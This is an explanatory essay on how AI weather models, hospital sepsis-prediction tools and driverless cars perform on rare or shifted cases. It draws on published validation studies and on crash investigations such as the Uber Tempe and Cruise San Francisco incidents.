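The standard measure for a single forecast is the root mean square error. Forecasters square the errors at all grid points, take their average weighted by area, and then take the square root. They do this separately for each variable, altitude and *lead time*, which is how far ahead the forecast looks.

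Most weather services also run an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states or random variations. If 15 of the 50 show a temperature above 35°C, the forecast probability is 30%. A common score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here $y$ is the observed outcome, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it somewhat when the forecasts are spread out. An ensemble therefore scores best on average when its probabilities match the true distribution of outcomes.

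*AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) compares ECMWF's neural-network ensemble with its physical one, using both ECMWF's own analyses of the weather and readings from balloons and ground stations. The network ensemble was up to 25% better, including on surface temperature, but worse on wind near the ground and on some conditions high in the atmosphere. When Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps in April 2025, both ensembles forecast too little rain, and the network ensemble forecast less than the physical one. One likely reason is the network ensemble's coarser grid, which is about 30 km compared with 9 km for the physical ensemble.

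### How the weather centres adopted them

ECMWF put the single-forecast version of AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025, after it had outperformed physical models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. The ensemble version followed on 1 July. The second version of both went live on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of the physical model (ECMWF, 2026).

That upgrade caused distribution shift because it changed how the physical system estimates the current weather, and AIFS starts from that estimate. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's surface temperature errors rose by up to 20% in tests. ECMWF found the problem before the switch because it could run both versions on the same days, and it fixed most of it by training the network further on a few months of the new data. A small loss of accuracy remained in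 the Arctic, probably because those months included little winter sea ice.

The US weather agency NOAA launched three models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The first makes single forecasts. NOAA built it by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). The second is an ensemble of 31 forecasts, which in early tests stayed useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead than those of the physical ensemble. The third combines the network ensemble with the physical one and consistently beat both. A spokesperson said the new models supplement the physical ones and are not meant to replace them.

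The US National Hurricane Center tested neural-network models before letting forecasters use them in operations from late June 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest published evidence for these models. Its authors include developers at Google DeepMind and staff of the Hurricane Center. Their model's five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. For the same accuracy, the model gives just over 30 hours' more warning. In September 2026, the hurricane specialist Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had been more accurate on storm tracks so far that year than even the Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

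The Center still leaves the final forecast to people. Its director, Michael Brennan, said its forecasters had been more accurate than the AI models as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in 2025, according to WLRN's *Hurricane season arrives with new forecast tools, ongoing worries about research cuts* (2026). The Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Brennan was describing one storm and Lowry a season's average, so both may be right.

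Averages can also hide weaknesses. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than physical models overall from 2020 to 2024, but less accurately for the few storms that turned suddenly.

### A model that had never seen a strong cyclone

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data, by removing strong storms from that data. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

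Researchers trained FourCastNet on several versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete, and another left out every snapshot in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly every snapshot with a cyclone of Category 3 or above, a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a control set of the same size by deleting snapshots at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the network on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

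The networks trained on the complete and control sets forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The network trained without strong storms tracked the cyclones about as well, but its forecast storms stopped strengthening near the limit of its training data, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already past that limit, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5 and gave no warning that the forecast was unreliable.

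The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because all three versions had similar accuracy on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. An agency that looked only at those scores could have bought the network trained without the strong storms and not discovered the problem until a major hurricane arrived.

The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data for one ocean at a time. A network trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and for 3 of them it did about as well as the network trained on complete data. The network trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better than the one trained without any strong tropical storms. So the network could apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

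This transfer had limits. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from higher latitudes with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two types. Weather that is new to one place is therefore less worrying if similar weather has occurred elsewhere. This may be why GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well.

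This is strong evidence about FourCastNet because the control set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. It is weaker evidence about other models. Sun and colleagues expected newer networks to share the limitation but did not test any. They chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes little compute.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues looked at real records instead. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. For every grid point on land outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond those limits in the test year counted as a record. In 2020 there were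 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

One hot spell can break records at thousands of neighbouring points, so the 162,751 records represent fewer separate heatwaves. Not all of the record temperatures are dangerous, because a mild January day can be a record for January.

Over all weather in 2020, the networks mostly had lower errors than HRES. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. The gap was widest for short-range forecasts, which people rely on for immediate warnings. The results for 2018 were similar.

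The networks' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. For heat, the errors were underpredictions, as though the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. HRES also slightly underpredicted record heat and wind, but by much less than the networks, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The networks forecast too few records as well as too mild ones. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events, according to the Karlsruhe institute where some of the work took place (KIT, 2026).

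### Why training on average error mutes extremes

Part of the explanation is the loss function. Suppose that today's conditions leave a 10% chance of 45°C next Tuesday and a 90% chance of 37°C, and the local record is 42°C. A network trained on squared error does best with the forecast $a$ that minimises

$$0.1(45-a)^2 + 0.9(37-a)^2$$

The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 37.8°C. The network would therefore never forecast a record in these conditions, although one would occur a tenth of the time, and on those days its forecast would be 7.2 degrees too low. A single run of a good physical model produces one possible outcome instead of the mean, so it would sometimes forecast the record of 45°C, but its average squared error over all days would be twice the network's.

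Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that it is unfair to compare an AI forecast of the mean with a single run of a physical model, such as ECMWF's HRES. They are right about the number of records, since a forecast of the mean will show too few. But the argument does not fully explain why the AI forecasts have larger errors on record days. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 37°C and a 10% chance of 45°C. The mean is 37.8°C, which is 7.2 degrees too low on days that reach 45°C. A single run drawn at random from the same possibilities would also be 7.2 degrees too low on those days, on average. To do better, HRES must either carry extra information about those days or tend to run warmer. Wessel and colleagues found that on record-hot days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physical ensemble more than 80% of the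 time.

A lack of examples is also part of the explanation. If the highest temperature in a place's training data is $r$, every correct answer for that place is at or below $r$, so lowering a higher forecast to $r$ reduces the training error or leaves it unchanged. Training therefore never favors forecasts above the local record and can discourage them. The network can still forecast above $r$ because it is trained on the whole globe, and what it learns from hotter places can carry over, much as what FourCastNet learned about cyclones carried over between oceans.

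### Ensembles narrow the gap

Training on the CRPS, or on similar measures of a whole distribution, doesn't push a network to forecast only the mean. Keeping a few of the 50 forecasts at 45°C improves the score if 45°C occurs a tenth of the time. Zhang and colleagues still expected such networks to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same history.

Wessel and colleagues tested two Google neural networks against ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, the networks' scores were 24% and 21% better than the ensemble's. A statistical correction of a kind that weather services routinely use improved the ensemble's score by 14%. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of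 heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the networks.

This is the best evidence so far that neural networks can forecast record heat, but the size of their advantage depends on which dataset they are scored against. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-hot cases in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The networks were clearly ahead when scored against the operational analysis. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and the physical ensemble did better on some night-time records. Readings from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check, and against those the networks were again ahead for records, by 7% to 19%.

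The study also covers only one year and one variable. It defines records relative to 1979–2017, but the networks had probably also trained on some later years, so they may have already seen some of the record heat. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may still have limits beyond their training data, but the networks forecast the record heat of 2022 at least as well as the physical ensemble did.

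Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one of the same Google models predicted storm location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones from 2025 that they scored. But it still forecast peak winds that were too weak, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors.

Neural networks forecast cyclone winds that are too weak partly because of their training data, since reanalysis on a coarse grid blurs the small core where winds are strongest. Alet and colleagues therefore also trained their network on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, with expert estimates of their winds. Its wind forecasts were then more accurate than those of NOAA's specialised hurricane model. At three days the improvement was 3.75 knots, about as much as physical models had gained in ten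 years. The cyclone database is about 10 megabytes and the global weather data about 20 terabytes, which suggests that a small amount of relevant data can matter more than a much larger amount of general weather data.

### Hybrids and simulated storms

Combining a network with a physical model helps when they make different mistakes. If two forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error of their average is

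$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If two forecasts have errors with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the error variance by a quarter. Alet and colleagues found that adding their network to the Hurricane Center's usual average of models reduced errors in storm position by 28% on average and errors in wind speed by 6%. At long lead times, the usual average predicted wind speed better than the network alone, so the physical models still contributed useful information.

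Supplying the missing extremes is harder, because giving rare storms more weight in training cannot help if the data contain none. Sun et al. and Zhang et al. both suggest simulating stronger events with physical models and adding them to the training data.

*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes one way to make such events. Hakim and Agrawal started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and used a weather model to search for small changes in its starting conditions that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. The method also worked for four other hurricanes. Sun and colleagues caution that developers still have to work out how to place artificial storms in realistic global weather without teaching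 a network to make physically impossible forecasts.

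## Sepsis warnings in hospitals

Hospitals can't check whether a sepsis warning was right as easily as forecasters can check a weather forecast. Experts disagree about which patients count as having sepsis, and doctors often start treatment before a warning appears, or because of one.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse have many other causes, so doctors are often unsure until later whether a patient has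 sepsis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to predict sepsis. Epic developed the model using data from 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays or emergency visits) at three health organisations.

The first version is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine-learning model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include the patient's age and other personal details, laboratory results, X-ray data and medicines. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

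Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which was included in software they already used. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), nobody had independently validated it before 2021, although Epic pointed to earlier research that had found it accurate.

### How to score a warning

The usual measure of such a model is the *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it:

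$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{sepsis}} > S_{\text{no sepsis}})$$

Ties count as half. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and coin flips would give 0.5.

Three measures depend on the alert threshold, unlike the AUROC. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who don't trigger one. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, which is what a nurse needs to know when one appears. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but usually reduces the share of alerts that are correct.

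### The 2021 test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

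The predictive value follows from their counts. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations and the model missed 1,709 of them, so it caught 843. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations altogether:

$$\frac{843}{6{,}971} \approx 12\%$$

Staff would therefore have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognise, and would probably have identified 183 patients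 whom staff might otherwise have missed.

Epic was right that the threshold is a choice, and a higher one would have reduced the false alarms. But it would also have missed at least as many cases, and it would not have changed the AUROC. The alerts could have helped the 183 patients who had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics promptly. That is one in every 38 patients with an alert, so the benefit depends on staff still paying attention after many other alerts.

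### The same model where sepsis is rarer

A hospital can't assume that the 12% will apply to its own patients, because predictive value depends on how common sepsis is. Let $p$ be the share of patients with sepsis, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

In Michigan, $p$ was 6.6% and $s$ was 33%. The model raised 6,128 false alarms among 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, so $1-c$ was 17.1%. Now suppose a second hospital installs the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 2% of its patients have sepsis. Of every 10,000 patients, 200 have sepsis and about 66 of them trigger an alert. The other 9,800 produce about 1,673 false alarms:

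$$\frac{66}{66 + 1{,}673} \approx 4\%$$

Staff there would have to assess about 26 patients to find one case. This is the prior probability shift described in the first section.

Hospitals also differ in how hard it is to tell patients with sepsis from those without it. In a study of nine hospitals, the first version of Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). One possible reason is that very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with it. The AUROC was 0.54 at a hospital where sepsis occurred in 12% of encounters and 0.72 at one where it occurred in 4%. At a hospital with little sepsis, the model may therefore distinguish these patients better than it did at Michigan and still produce many false alarms.

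Those figures appear in Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pools tests of the first version at 11 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, and its margin of error did not overlap with Epic's range. The 11 results are not fully independent, since nine come from the same study and the other two cover overlapping periods at the University of Michigan. But even the highest AUROC at any site, 0.72, was below Epic's lowest figure.

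### Learning from the treatment

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss some cases. According to the University of Michigan, he argued that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them.

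The first version also used antibiotics as an input. This creates *label leakage*, in which the inputs already contain signs of the answer. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 10:55. A model that gives weight to antibiotics will raise its score soon after 10:00. If the test includes every score before 10:55, the higher score will count as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

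Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* by scoring the first version in three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.) In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

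| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row matters most for Epic's claim that the model finds patients whom staff would miss. The model ranked patients no better than chance before staff acted.

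Leakage explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions are harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop could come from the harder task and the other 0.06 from the model's dependence on what clinicians had done.

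*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from 145,885 emergency department encounters at two county hospitals in Houston in 2023. When a patient had both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after onset half the time, and the median warning was 0 minutes. Only 7.6% of alerts came within the six hours before sepsis began.

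### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. It adds together the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3. Under the usual computer version of that definition, a patient has sepsis if staff order a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function worsens by a set amount. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 health organisations still used the old one.

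*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own data. The researchers set a separate threshold for each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded |
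|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every health system. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its predictive value from 7% to 14%. The results agree with Epic's own tests of the new version, which gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

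The new version also seems to depend less on clinicians. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan it was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the old version in a similar test at the same hospital, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the staff.

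However, the differences between hospital systems are large. The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or get far more alerts. The model did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. MetroHealth had the least sepsis but a better predictive value than Michigan, because only 4% of its patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with 17% in Michigan.

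The last column of the table shows a limitation. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores are unreliable. They therefore left out patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all sepsis cases in Michigan.

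Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing staff the scores, so alerts could not change treatment and thereby affect which patients counted as having sepsis. They applied three official or widely used definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, so a hospital's choice of definition can substantially change the reported accuracy.

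They found little or no loss of accuracy when they counted only scores from before antibiotic or culture orders, and concluded that the new version did not have the old one's problem. This is mostly convincing, but under the Sepsis-3 definition the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may still be relying partly on signs that staff already suspect sepsis.

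### Counting patients or counting scores

Most of these AUROCs use a single score per patient, usually the highest one before sepsis began. In practice, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and any of them can set off an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation by patient with evaluation by individual score on 31,951 hospitalisations at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, using the new version without local retraining.

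The model had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised about 6 false alerts for every true one when the researchers evaluated it per patient. When they instead tested each hour whether a patient's recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the model raised 24 false alerts for every true one.

One reason is that the per-patient method treats the two groups differently. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which is up to 32 scores. For patients without it, they took the highest from the whole stay, but half of those patients left within 4.7 hours and so had no more than about 19. Suppose every score were a random number. The highest of 32 would still beat the highest of 19 with probability

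$$\frac{32}{32+19} \approx 0.63$$

A useless model would look better than chance on such a pair of patients. The real effect is harder to calculate, because a patient's successive scores are similar and some patients without sepsis stayed for days, giving them more chances at a high score. The per-patient method also ignores false alerts a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay.

The Tufts result is probably near the pessimistic end. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, perhaps because all four systems in their study had retrained the model. But the alert burden was heavy there too, as staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis.

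Hospitals often reduce this burden by muting further alerts on a patient for several hours after the first, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend. At Tufts, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then hid alerts closer to the onset. Muting may still be worthwhile if staff would otherwise ignore every alert, but a hospital needs to test the model with the mute switched on.

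### Moving Sepsis Watch from Duke to Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is evidence that a sepsis model can keep its accuracy in a new place without retraining. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in sequence and so can account for how they change. Duke trained it on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018.

*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital group in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This is a good result, given that the patients were in another state, at a different type of hospital, and treated during the COVID-19 pandemic.

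An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives alert figures for the largest department. A low threshold would catch nearly every case about seven hours ahead, but it would produce 147 alerts a day, of which 2.1% would be correct. A higher threshold would catch 84% of cases about four hours ahead, with 29 alerts a day, of which 20% would be correct.

Sepsis Watch had its highest AUROC, 0.960, at an emergency department with no hospital attached. But with the threshold set so that 20% of alerts were right, it caught only 27% of the sepsis cases there, compared with 61% to 76% at the other three departments. Sepsis was probably rarer there, which makes it harder to catch most cases while keeping 20% of alerts right, even with a high AUROC.

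Nobody has tested Sepsis Watch and Epic's new version on the same patients, so we can't conclude that Sepsis Watch is better. The Ohio study covered only emergency departments, which seem to be the easiest setting. At Mass General Brigham, the Epic model's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Valan and colleagues, who include staff of the Duke institute behind Sepsis Watch, also did not check how well the system performed before treatment began. Its inputs include medicines, and its definition of sepsis requires an order for a blood culture, so leakage is possible.

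### Whether patients do better

An accurate sepsis model won't save anyone if staff ignore its warnings or would have acted just as quickly without them. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the Epic model had improved patients' outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues (2023) reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts.

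The study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis, which could seriously bias the result. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases a year and 150 of those patients die. New alerts then make staff more watchful, and they record another 500 mild cases, of whom 5 die. The death rate falls from 15% to 10.3%, and the odds of death fall by about 35%, even though the alerts saved no lives. This kind of bias could account for much of Cull and colleagues' result, but the alerts may still have had some effect.

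A study by Burgin and colleagues, which Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the Epic model. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths, so the new version's better accuracy is not yet evidence of better survival. Some studies of other sepsis alert systems have reported fewer deaths, while others found no change in care or outcomes.

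Successful alerts would also make the model harder to evaluate and update. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020), an account of how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns that an alert may lead staff to treat a patient who then never develops sepsis. The hospital's data would show a high score followed by no sepsis, as it would after a false alarm. If the hospital retrained the model on that data without correcting for the treatment, the model would learn to give lower scores to patients like those its alerts had helped.

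## Driverless cars on public roads

A road crash is much easier to identify than a case of sepsis, and American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes involving their driverless cars. The evidence is therefore fairly reliable, and most of it favours Waymo, the Alphabet company with the most established service. But serious crashes are rare, and some arise from situations so odd that engineers may never think to test for them.

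### From sensors to steering

Waymo's cars sense their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Driverless software typically handles this data in three stages. *Perception* turns the sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist". *Prediction* estimates where each object may go in the next few seconds. *Planning* chooses the car's path, using both learned functions and hand-written rules.

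A simple planner would choose the path with the lowest expected cost:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{j} p_j\, C(a,j)$$

Here $a$ is a possible path for the car, $p_j$ is the predicted probability of future $j$, and $C(a,j)$ is a penalty that measures how bad that path would be in that future. Say the penalty is 1,000,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for braking. If the predicted chance that she steps into the road is 1 in 1,000, carrying on has an expected penalty of 1,000, so the car brakes. If the predicted chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected penalty is only 0.1, so the car doesn't brake. If that prediction is far too low, the car can hit her even with a perfect planner.

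Waymo's software can also send a question about an unusual scene to a remote assistant, a person who gives information or advice but does not steer. Engineers class the system as Level 4, which means it must do all the driving without human intervention, including stopping safely if something goes wrong, but only within its operating domain.

### Why rare situations dominate the risk

Suppose that 99.9% of a fleet's miles are ordinary and produce 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. The other 0.1% are strange in some way and produce 1,000 per million. With these invented numbers, the overall rate per million miles is

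$$0.999 \times 0.1 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1$$

The strange miles cause about 91% of the crashes. Halving the crash rate on ordinary miles would reduce the total by less than 5%.

Odd situations also differ from one another. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a fleet meets each kind once per 100 million miles on average. After 300 million miles, the fleet has an $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, chance of never having met a particular kind, so roughly 500 kinds would still be new. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would then meet about 20 of those each week. Human drivers meet new situations too, but they usually know from experience outside driving what a flood is, or that a person might be under the car.

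### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected the pedestrian in time, 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but it kept changing its label for her and so could not predict her path. It never settled on "pedestrian", partly because she was not at a crosswalk and Uber had not programmed it to allow for jaywalkers.

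The label software gives an object affects how it predicts the object will move. A car in a traffic lane usually continues along the lane, while a person with a bicycle may be crossing it. If the software starts a new forecast each time the label changes, it loses the evidence that the object has been moving steadily sideways. That evidence would be enough to avoid a collision, whatever the object was.

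The software recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed hard braking and steering, as it was designed to do to prevent erratic driving, according to The Standard. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour, for example, needs about 80 feet to stop under hard braking. It would cover about 330 feet in the 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact, so braking soon after that detection would have left plenty of room. In 1.2 seconds it would cover about 70 feet, so even with full braking the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly.

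The last safeguard was a human safety driver, who was watching a video on a mobile device. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months earlier. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but it gives little indication of how the new software would handle a different unusual case.

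### A crash that Cruise's software misread

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the event as a side-impact collision, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

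Pulling over is sensible after most side impacts because it gets the car out of traffic. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that three errors led the car to pull over here instead of making an emergency stop. The system failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

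Exponent's analysis was part of a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. The technical findings are still credible because they are unflattering to Cruise. The firm's conclusions about Cruise's honesty deserve more caution.

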